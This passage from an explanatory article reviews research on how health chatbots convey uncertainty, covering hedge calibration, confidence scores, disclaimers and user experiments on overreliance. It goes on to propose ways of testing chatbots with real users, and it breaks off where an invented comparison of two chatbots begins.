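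The average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across models on new questions from the same set, and from 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different set. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who learned from one subject how often GPT-5's answers are correct when they include "probably" could therefore be badly misled on another.

Much of the apparent consistency in how the models ranked their hedges came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without the unhedged sentences, the consistency of Qwen3-32B's ranking fell from 0.88 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is the same order every time and 0 is no relationship. Consistency also fell for three of the four other models in that comparison, but by less. Users can therefore learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but much less from whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

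Instructions did not fix this. When Liu and Cohan told four models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, the confidence levels behind different hedges moved closer together. Larger models used each hedge more consistently across subjects but didn't distinguish better between hedges.

### Giving the model the numbers

If the problem is how a model estimates its own confidence, giving it the probabilities might help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models 100 probabilities at a time, presented as the output of a program that predicts events such as floods, cancer or a severe allergic reaction to a drug. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was.

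The researchers scored whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1 (best). This score is not an ECE. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and it used phrases in close to the sense experts give them. It also chose the same phrase whenever it was given the same numbers. For uncertainty it scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. Most kept to phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were. Stating the most likely value and the amount of data behind it did not help, which suggests the difficulty lies in choosing the words.

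The scores for uncertainty may be too low. Even the least certain predictions were fairly precise. In one with a most likely risk of 45%, for example, nearly all the values would have fallen between about 32% and 59%. "Completely uncertain" didn't fit any of the predictions, yet models lost points for leaving phrases unused. When the researchers compared the phrases with the spread of the probabilities instead of the amount of data behind them, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. That is still far below its score for likelihood, so developers shouldn't assume that a model that describes how likely a risk is can also describe how certain that estimate is.

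### Rewriting an answer to match its confidence

Yeh and colleagues' method leaves less of the wording to the model. It measures how likely an answer is to be right, finds hedging phrases that express about that much confidence, and has a model rewrite the answer with them.

The method needs two things in advance. One is a dictionary of hedges. The researchers collected expressions from three large models, had another model insert each one into a range of statements, and asked three small models to rate how confident the results sounded. Each entry records the average rating and how much the ratings varied. The other is a correction for overconfidence, which the researchers fitted on questions with known answers:

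μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b)

Here *μ* is the measured confidence and *μ′* is the corrected confidence. The logit function converts a number between 0 and 1 into one with no upper or lower limit, and σ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting sets *w* and *b* so that the corrected confidence matches the share of correct answers as closely as possible.

Suppose someone asks for the upper limit for magnesium from supplements:

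1. The system generates 20 answers and groups them by meaning. In this example, 18 of them give 350 mg a day. It keeps the first answer from this largest group.
2. It measures the confidence. With agreement as the signal, this is 18 out of 20, or 0.90.
3. It applies the correction. If w is 0.8 and b is −0.9, then 0.90 becomes about 0.70, because this model has turned out to be wrong more often than its agreement suggests.
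4. It searches the dictionary for the 30 hedges with average ratings closest to 0.70. From these it picks the five that best match both the average and the spread.
5. A language model receives the original answer and the five hedges and rewrites the answer. "The limit is 350 mg a day" might become "The limit is probably 350 mg a day."

The researchers tested this on five open models and three sets of general questions. With agreement as the signal, the method reduced the ECE of the written answers by 45% to 59% when the correction was fitted on questions from the same set, and by 30% to 62% when it was fitted on a different set. A second measure, which penalizes wrong answers most heavily when readers agree that they sound sure, improved by up to 66%. The method also did better than telling the model to hedge when unsure.

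These results are promising, but the same three small language models that helped build the dictionary also judged how confident the answers sounded. Yeh and colleagues checked those models against human ratings in an existing collection, but no people read the rewritten answers. The method also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, and generating 20 answers takes a lot of computation. A correction fitted on questions with good sources may also fail when a chatbot has only an incorrect page, because Han and colleagues found that confidence is a much poorer guide to accuracy in that case.

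### Being sure that the evidence is weak

Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence would not show how strong the evidence is, because a model can be rightly sure that the evidence is weak. If someone asks whether magnesium helps people fall asleep, a chatbot that has found Mah and Pitre's review could be 98% sure that its authors rated the evidence as low quality. The 98% is the chatbot's confidence that it has read the review correctly, while the "low" rating describes the evidence from the trials, so neither can replace the other.

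A rewriting system that confuses the model's confidence with the strength of the evidence could make answers worse. Suppose all 20 answers state that magnesium "may help a little". Because they agree, the system would choose very confident wording and might write "magnesium certainly helps a little", removing a "may" that reflected the weak trials. The rewritten answer about the upper limit has the opposite problem, because "probably" makes an official figure sound unsettled. Yeh and colleagues did not look for these errors, since they scored every answer as either right or wrong.

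Calibration is hard to measure where the science is unsettled, because computing expected calibration error (ECE) requires an answer key, and nobody can yet mark "magnesium helps people sleep" as right or wrong. Developers could test calibration on claims about published ratings, such as "reviewers rated this evidence as low in 2021", because they can check those. Models are poor at stating evidence grades from memory, so a well-calibrated model would show low confidence and look up the rating.

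The wording should then keep the two kinds of doubt apart. These invented answers show the four combinations:

| | The system is very likely to be right | The system could easily be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is settled | "Smoking causes lung cancer." | "There is an official upper limit for magnesium from supplements. I think it is 350 mg a day for adults in the US, but I haven't looked it up." |
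| The evidence is weak | "Magnesium may help you fall asleep a little sooner. I found a published review that rated the evidence as low." | "I don't know of any trials in people who work rotating shifts, but I haven't searched for them." |

A single confidence score would be near 100% for both answers in the left-hand column, although only one of them describes settled science. To produce all four answers, a system needs a rating of the evidence and a measure of its own reliability, and it must attach each to the right part of the sentence.

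## Telling users that the answer may be wrong

Even a well-calibrated chatbot can mislead people if they can't tell when it is unsure. Suppose someone asks what the upper limit is for magnesium from supplements, and the chatbot is only fairly sure that the answer is 350 mg a day. The table gives invented examples of how it could convey that doubt.

| Signal | Example |
|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information," under every conversation |
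| Explanation of risks | A few screens before the first question, with examples of chatbots making up doses or sources |
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think the limit is 350 mg a day." |
| Score for the whole answer | "Confidence: 70%" |
| Mark on a single claim | An answer in plain text with only "350 mg" highlighted |

A disclaimer or an explanation of risks can only make people more careful in general. Hedges, scores and marks can also show them which answers to check, if they appear mostly on wrong answers.

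### Right answers count too

*Overreliance* means following a system's answer when it is wrong. Any sufficiently frightening warning will reduce overreliance by making people ignore the chatbot, but they will then miss its right answers too. The main test of a warning is therefore whether it reduces reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 health answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. These are invented acceptance rates:

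| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 90% (72 answers) | 80% (16 answers) |
| General warning | 75% (60 answers) | 65% (13 answers) |
| Targeted signal | 85% (68 answers) | 45% (9 answers) |

The general warning lowers both rates by 15 percentage points. Because most answers are right, users give up 12 right answers to avoid 3 wrong ones. With the targeted signal, they give up 4 right answers and avoid 7 wrong ones.

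Whether a trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The break-even point is the number of right answers that users give up for each wrong one they avoid:

break-even = (p × R) / ((1 − p) × W)

- *p* is the share of answers that are right.
- *R* is the fall in the share of right answers that users follow.
- *W* is the fall in the share of wrong answers that users follow.

For the general warning, the break-even point is (0.8 × 0.15) / (0.2 × 0.15) = 4, so the warning does more good than harm only if following a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as ignoring a right one. That may be true for drug doses, but probably not for advice about bedtime routines. For the targeted signal, the break-even point is about 0.6.

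If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, the general warning's break-even point would rise from 4 to 19. General warnings therefore become harder to justify as models improve. Experiments can also make warnings look better than they are, because researchers often make half or more of the answers wrong.

### What people assume without a signal

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how far users' confidence in an answer differs from the model's own. In the main experiments, 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each was correct. The questions came from a broad set of exams and a trivia collection, so the study did not test health advice.

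People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. They were also less able to tell right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence was. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This is a difficulty for health chatbots because explaining weak evidence properly takes more words, which may make readers more confident in the answer.

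The team then had the models open their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate and they got better at spotting wrong answers. Wording can therefore convey some of the information in a model's probabilities. But the participants were estimating probabilities, and people deciding whether to take a pill may react differently.

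### "I'm not sure, but"

The most useful experiment on hedges is in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 404 American adults eight difficult yes/no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot so that four were right and four were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. The other two saw hedges on half of the answers, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The fourth group had no AI.

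First-person hedges raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges the share was 67.9%, a smaller gain that could be due to chance. The difference between the two hedged groups could also be due to chance, so these results don't show that first-person wording works better. The wording did affect how willing people were to rely on the system. On a five-point scale, their willingness averaged 2.91 with first-person hedges, 3.36 with impersonal hedges and 3.25 with no hedges.

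An additional analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The table gives the share of answers that participants followed.

| Group | Right, no hedge | Right, hedged | Wrong, no hedge | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 88.5% | – | 67.0% | – |
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

Both kinds of hedge reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, though the difference was modest. A first-person hedge reduced agreement by 8.4 points for wrong answers and 3 points for right ones. An impersonal hedge had larger effects, 15.2 and 11.7 points, but the gap between them was smaller. These figures come from only four right and four wrong answers, so another set of questions could give different results.

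The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably had a selective effect because they prompted people to check, and checking exposes wrong answers more often than right ones. In the first-person group, participants said they had used their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of the others. That group also followed fewer wrong answers that had no hedge than people who saw only plain answers did. Seeing a few hedges may have made them warier of the system in general.

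Which answers are hedged would matter much more in a real chatbot. Based on the first-person figures, if a chatbot were right 90% of the time and hedged at random, users would give up about three right answers for each wrong one they avoided. If it hedged only on answers that were as likely to be wrong as right, they would avoid nearly three wrong answers for each right one they gave up.

People also still relied too much on the AI when it hedged. Those who saw its wrong answers with a first-person hedge gave the same answers 48% of the time, compared with 35% for people without the AI. Overall, the group without AI got 74.2% of the questions right, slightly more than any group with it. But the AI in the study was wrong half the time, so this doesn't mean people would be better off without today's chatbots.

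Participants' explanations for the hedges show that people easily confuse the model's uncertainty with uncertainty in the evidence. In the impersonal group ("it's not clear"), 51.5% thought the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information or that the question was inherently hard, and only 7.4% blamed the AI's limitations. In the first-person group ("I'm not sure"), the figures were 41.3% and 20.7%. The first-person wording therefore led more people to attribute the hedge to the AI, but many still took it as a comment on the science. A chatbot could be more explicit and say, "I may be remembering this number wrongly."

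### Disclaimers

Disclaimers have become rare in the answers themselves. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to successive models, three times each, and counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The average share of answers with such a statement fell every year:

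| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the averages don't show how widely rates varied between companies. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash still included a disclaimer in 57.2% of answers. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in 1.8% of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%. Across all years, disclaimers were most common in answers about symptoms and mental health, and least common in answers about medicines and drug interactions (2.5%), where a mistake can be especially dangerous.

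The count doesn't show that chatbots have stopped warning people. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than "I am an AI" because it tells the user what to do. They also tested the models through the interface for software developers, so they could not see the standing notice that apps such as ChatGPT display near the conversation. They report that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell to 1.05% in 2025, but that is hard to reconcile with their figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added one to 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

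Sharma and colleagues argue that every medical answer should carry a disclaimer, adapted to how serious the question is. That would be worthwhile only if disclaimers change what people do, and the evidence that they do is weak. In a German experiment published in 2026, 508 adults read a chatbot conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first saw a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but by less than the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

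Many participants may not have taken in the warning, since 55% failed to recall correctly what they had been told about the chatbot's sources. However, excluding them from the analysis made little difference. Participants' trust was much more closely related to their existing attitudes to chatbots than to the disclaimer. The topic also carried little personal risk, and a warning about a drug dose might get more attention.

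The main test of a disclaimer is whether it makes people trust wrong answers less. The experiment can't show this, because everything the chatbot said about sunscreen was correct. If trust had fallen, people would have been trusting accurate information less.

### Explaining the risks

A fuller explanation of the risks does have an effect. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", or a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each card named and explained a risk and gave an example of a conversation in which the chatbot replied inappropriately. Participants had to wait five seconds before responding to each card, and then rated its importance. Both groups then read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT.

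People who had seen the cards trusted AI less for health information, at 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13. This was a small to medium effect (d = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how language models work made no clear difference.

The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence in that decision was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' written comments may explain this result, since many concluded that they should verify important information but few said what they would verify or how. Some also misunderstood the cards. One participant took an example about privacy to mean that an AI could look up a real person's medical records.

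The cards' effects depended on how much people already knew about AI, which the researchers measured with two questions. Without the cards, people who knew least trusted AI most and were most confident about when to use it. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. Confidence rose only among people who knew more about AI, and it fell among those who disliked analytical thinking. The fall may mean that people who had been too sure of themselves became more realistic.

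The cards made people less inclined to prefer AI over a search engine for medical questions and for help with living with a condition. They made no clear difference for emotional companionship, where people preferred AI whether or not they had seen the cards.

This experiment is the best evidence that developers can reduce trust in health chatbots, but it did not test whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers. If lower trust makes people reject right and wrong answers equally, the cards work like the general warning in the invented example. Real users may also skip the several screens of cards that paid participants had to read.

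### A score for the whole answer

A confidence score can differ from one answer to the next, and people say they want this information. Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways respondents checked its answers.

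The team interviewed eight users, who understood such scores in different ways. Some took "85%" to mean that the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others thought that 85% of the statements were accurate, or that 85% of the answer came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she would not need to. That reading makes a score harmful, because it discourages the checking that the score should prompt.

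Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw one answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, and the wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people also saw a confidence label (high or low), a confidence percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, or sources with a sentence about how far those sources agreed. Others saw only the answer.

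People who saw a signal of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. They rated right answers only 0.15 points higher than wrong ones. The researchers had assigned the signals regardless of whether the answers were right. The results suggest that the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers would have doubled to about 0.3 points if every signal had been accurate, which is still small. People were more sceptical of the medical answers than of the others, but the confidence signals were not clearly more or less effective for medical answers.

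The differences between types of signal disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This matters little for health advice, because users at home usually get no such feedback. Trust fell especially sharply when an answer shown with high confidence turned out to be wrong, so developers have a commercial reason, as well as a medical one, not to overstate confidence.

### Marks on parts of an answer

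A single uncertainty score for a health answer that contains a dozen claims doesn't show which claims are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared scores for whole answers with more detailed displays. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini that were right half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red. The table gives the share of answers that people followed.

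| Display | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

None of the displays widened the gap, which was the main test of whether they were useful. The gap stayed about the same with the two detailed displays and was smaller with a single score, though that decrease could be due to chance. The share of correct final answers did not clearly change either.

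Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often overall, possibly because marking a few words in red made the rest of the answer seem to have been checked, although the colours reflected only how probable each word was.

A different side effect of the scores for reasoning steps was that people did less checking of their own. They opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. But they were no more accurate, so they may instead have trusted the scores too much.

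The model's scores were probably part of the problem. Such scores are often overconfident, and the team deliberately did not select questions for which the scores were good. The experiment therefore tested the kind of scores developers can produce now, and better scores might help. The participants were also unusually well prepared, since all had degrees, some familiarity with data analysis and experience with language models. Ordinary users might find a diagram of reasoning steps harder to use.

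*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that picks out doubtful claims in a long answer, ranks them, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests a way to check it. The study compared this interface with simple labels of low, medium or high support on each sentence. The 18 participants, aged 18 to 26, read about historical figures, events and scientific topics, so this was not a health study. Each participant could make up to five checks per text.

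With the simple labels, people wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on claims that contained no error. With U-Lens they wasted 0.13, and they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They also judged 72.5% of the claims correctly, compared with 62.5% with the simple labels, but this difference could be chance because there were so few participants.

The main risk of marking some sentences as uncertain is that people stop reading the unmarked ones critically. One participant said there was "no way" he would verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. In a health answer, a wrong dose left unmarked could therefore be more dangerous than the same error in an answer with no marks. Few people will spend 20 minutes checking an answer about magnesium, so a health chatbot would have to mark only the one or two claims that matter most.

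### When hedges are in the wrong place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) directly tested how much the placement of hedges matters, using a puzzle unrelated to health. An AI had to place pieces according to a person's instructions, but the person could not see which piece it had chosen. The 210 participants read recordings of these exchanges and decided whether to accept each move.

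Some participants saw the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction. Others saw a precise description of the piece. Two more groups saw that description with hedges on some moves. For one group, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. For the other, they hedged whenever the model's stated beliefs were spread over many pieces.

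| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

Compared with the description alone, well-placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and of right moves by 5. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points and of right moves by 18. On the moves in this experiment, the model's uncertainty identified errors no better than chance, so these hedges were in effect placed at random.

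Kim and colleagues also placed their hedges at random, yet theirs did slightly more good than harm. (The first-person hedges improved accuracy, although Poelitz and colleagues say in their summary of the experiment that hedging did not.) The results may differ because people answering the medical questions could look things up, while people judging the puzzle could not see the board. If so, a misplaced hedge does little harm when users can easily check the claim, because they will find that it was right. When they can't check, they have to take the hedge at face value. A chatbot can therefore hedge more freely on an official upper limit than on whether someone's chest pain is serious. For the chest pain, it should say where to get help instead of leaving the user to interpret a "maybe".

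The precise description was also more selective than any hedge, since it reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without affecting acceptance of right ones. Participants knew which piece they wanted, so a clear description let them notice a mismatch. People with health questions know their own age, country and medicines. If an answer includes "this limit is for healthy adults in the US", someone with kidney disease can see that it may not apply to them, even if the chatbot hasn't detected a problem. The description won't help them notice that the limit itself is wrong, because they have nothing to compare it with.

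### Doubt that comes with a next step

These experiments favour warnings that identify a particular claim and make it easy to check. If the chatbot can search, it should usually do that first, because looking up the magnesium limit removes most of the doubt about it. If it can't, it could say that it is giving the number from memory, and then add:

> Please check the number with a pharmacist before taking a high dose, especially if you have kidney problems or take other medicines.

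The user then learns whom to ask and when asking matters most. If the chatbot added the same sentence to every answer, including those it had just looked up, the sentence would become a disclaimer again.

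## Testing answers with the people who will use them

Advice to check a dose with a pharmacist doesn't help a user who stops reading before reaching it. Experts can grade a chatbot's answer for accuracy, wording and sources, but their grades don't show what users will ask, notice, believe or do. In the *BMJ Open* audit, for example, experts judged whether answers could plausibly mislead an ordinary user, but no ordinary users took part.

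### What gets lost in conversation

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Doctors had agreed on the best type of care for each case and listed the relevant conditions.

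When the models received the full description, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. People using the models chose the right type of care less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Information got lost in both directions:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Named one in conversation with a user |
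|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Users often left out important details. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the symptoms of gallstones didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

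Users also had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those conditions were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

A small difference in what users typed could greatly change the advice they got. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room. It correctly recommended emergency care to the other, who had added that the headache came on suddenly. If it had asked how the headache began, it could have given both the right advice.

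These figures do not measure the error rates of today's chatbots, because the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and companies have since replaced all three models. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models will lead to better results for users. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap, because an answer needed only one correct condition to count, and a model that lists many possibilities has more chances to include one. The scenarios had agreed answers, so the study did not test how well people understand weak or disputed evidence.

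### Exams and simulated patients

Developers would save time and money if a cheaper test could predict how well users will do. Bean and colleagues tried two such tests. For the first, they gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had trouble with different cases. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right type of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

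Simulations have since become more realistic. *MTDiag* (2026) simulates users with a model trained on real people's chats with ChatGPT. This model's messages are vaguer and less complete than an ordinary chatbot's. The approach could help developers find problems early, but they would still need to check the model's predictions against real users. A test's design also affects how often models appear to misjudge the urgency of a case, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026).

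### A chatbot against a web page

A chatbot may look useful in a trial simply because the control group got no information. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) also compared chatbots with official health material, which is a more demanding test. The participants were parents in the US, Canada and the UK who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and other cancers. Some parents got no message, while the others spent at least three minutes either talking to one of two chatbots or reading official material, such as a CDC web page. One chatbot gave short, conversational replies, and the other used the model's usual longer style.

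In an analysis of 930 parents, the conversational chatbot immediately raised their stated intention to vaccinate by 7.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no message. The other chatbot raised it by 10.3 points. The official material did about as well as the other chatbot and raised intention by 5.2 points more than the conversational one.

After 15 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect. After 45 days, parents who had read the official material were still 7.4 points above those who got no message and 5.6 points above those who had used the conversational chatbot. The written material's effect also lasted longer in the final trial, which had nearly 1,300 parents, according to Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026). Neither the chatbots nor the material increased the share of parents who said their child had received the vaccine.

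Grading the text would not have revealed this, since a clinician checked 50 of the chatbots' messages and found them all accurate and appropriate. Asking parents how they felt could also have misled the researchers, because parents rated the wordier chatbot as more empathetic than the official material.

The trial may overstate how well the web page works, because few parents at home would spend three minutes reading it. About 28% of the 930 parents were also missing from the 45-day analysis. The trial is also limited because the researchers instructed the chatbots to persuade. Persuasion is a reasonable goal for a vaccine with strong evidence behind it, but a chatbot that made people equally keen on magnesium would have failed. A test of health information therefore has to compare what people believe with what the evidence supports.

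Asking people what they intend to do can also miss a real effect. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, 2025) reports a trial among parents of schoolgirls in China. Two weeks of access to a chatbot made no clear difference to how willing parents said they were to vaccinate. But 49.1% of the parents with access consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of those who received usual care. Sehgal and colleagues point out that the parents with access were also almost four times as likely to book or obtain the vaccine. The trial can't show whether a good leaflet would have worked as well.

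### Correct advice that sounds wrong

Users may reject a correct answer because it conflicts with common sense, as Landrum and colleagues found. For example, one of their chest pain scripts recommended treating acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely. On a five-point credibility scale, participants rated intuitive advice 3.46 and accurate but unexpected advice 3.12. The gap was 0.20 points for diet and 0.48 for chest pain.

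That is nearly as large as the effect of the advice's source. Participants rated advice at 3.53 when it came from a human nurse, 3.21 from ChatGPT and 3.13 from an "AI nurse", described as a system trained on medical data.

People who were more sceptical of medicine, for example because they felt they understood their health better than most doctors, rated the AI nurse, but not ChatGPT, as more competent. The relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.18, explaining about 3% of the variation in ratings) and came from an exploratory analysis. Participants overall still considered the human nurse more competent. If the finding holds up, a specialised health chatbot might reach people who ignore doctors, but it might also mislead them more easily. The experiment included no clearly wrong advice, so it can't show whether sceptics would have noticed an error.

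### Building the questions

A test of how well a chatbot conveys uncertainty needs questions with different kinds of answers. If every question has weak evidence behind it, a chatbot that hedges everything will get a perfect score. One workable design has 50 questions in each of four groups:

| Group | Example | What the answer should convey |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Does smoking cause lung cancer? | Yes, without a hedge |
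| Weak evidence | Does magnesium help people fall asleep? | A possible small benefit, with low-certainty evidence |
| Contested | Does graded exercise help people with ME/CFS? | What the main guidelines say and why they differ |
| Recently changed | Does my baby still need the rotavirus vaccine? | The current advice, its date and the reason for the change |

Each group should include some questions whose correct answer sounds wrong. Testers should write the answer key from published reviews and guidelines before they see any chatbot's answers. They shouldn't ask a model to grade the evidence, since the models that Tayebi Arasteh tested did no better than guessing. Two people should write the key independently and discuss their differences, because trained human raters disagree too. They should also recheck the answers for the recently changed group before every test. A key written in February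 2026 would have been out of date for American vaccine schedules by April.

### Scoring the answers

Scorers should record factual errors separately from how certain the answer sounds. For certainty, each answer gets one of three labels:

- *Matched* means that the answer sounds about as certain as the key.
- *Overstated* means that it sounds more certain. On a contested question, it might present one guideline's position as the only one.
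- *Understated* means that it sounds less certain. On a recently changed question, it might make a vaccine sound doubtful when only the policy has changed.

People should do at least some of the scoring. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that words expressing confidence or doubt affected the judgments of every model tested, although more capable models were less affected. This is a particular problem here because the test is about such words. Newer models may be better judges, but developers should compare their scores with human ones before relying on them.

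### Repeating the questions

Testers need several answers to each question, because page order and leading questions can change a chatbot's conclusion. They could use three wordings (neutral, hopeful and sceptical) and two page orders, and run each combination three times. This would produce 18 answers per question, or 3,600 for the whole set. A model could label most of them, and people could check a sample.

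The identical runs are needed because answers vary even when nothing has changed. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) repeatedly asked chatbots to find studies on medical questions and checked which of the studies in Cochrane reviews they returned. It scored the overlap between runs from 0 (no studies in common) to 1 (the same studies). ChatGPT 5.5 scored 0.80, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56. If a hopeful question changes the label no more often than repeating the same question does, the wording is probably not the cause.

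### Measuring what users take away

The next step is to randomly assign people to one of the chatbots or to a good existing source, such as an official web page. They should type their own questions. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants clicked "Send" on a question the researchers had written, so everyone saw the same conversation, but the researchers could not learn what people leave out when they describe a problem themselves.

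Researchers should then measure three things:

- *Belief.* Ask how sure researchers are that magnesium helps people fall asleep, and how large the benefit is likely to be. Scorers can compare the replies with the same answer key, so that they count overstatement and understatement in people's heads as well as in the text.
- *Choice.* Ask what people would do, with doing nothing as one of the options. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), participants in urban India compared a chatbot that followed medical guidelines with one whose advice fitted local norms. They then said whose advice they would accept and why.
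- *Memory.* Ask the belief questions again several weeks later, without showing the answer. People may remember "magnesium helps" and forget "the trials were small".

Some of the answers should be wrong, so that researchers can also test for overreliance. They must correct the errors before participants leave.

Trust and satisfaction are easier to measure, but they can rise without any benefit. GPT-4o users in Bean and colleagues' study were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they were worse at naming relevant conditions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which was offered to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App, asked participants whether they felt prepared, confident and satisfied. Those questions suit a tool that helps people get ready for an appointment, but the answers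 can't show whether someone has understood the evidence for a treatment.

Participants should resemble the people who will use the chatbot, including those who have trouble reading or distrust doctors. Neil Sehgal, who led the HPV trial, told Penn Engineering that researchers need to evaluate such tools in the communities that might use them, and that translating a prompt is not enough.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

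Suppose two chatbots answer all 200 questions once, in neutral wording, and neither makes a factual error. The numbers are invented.

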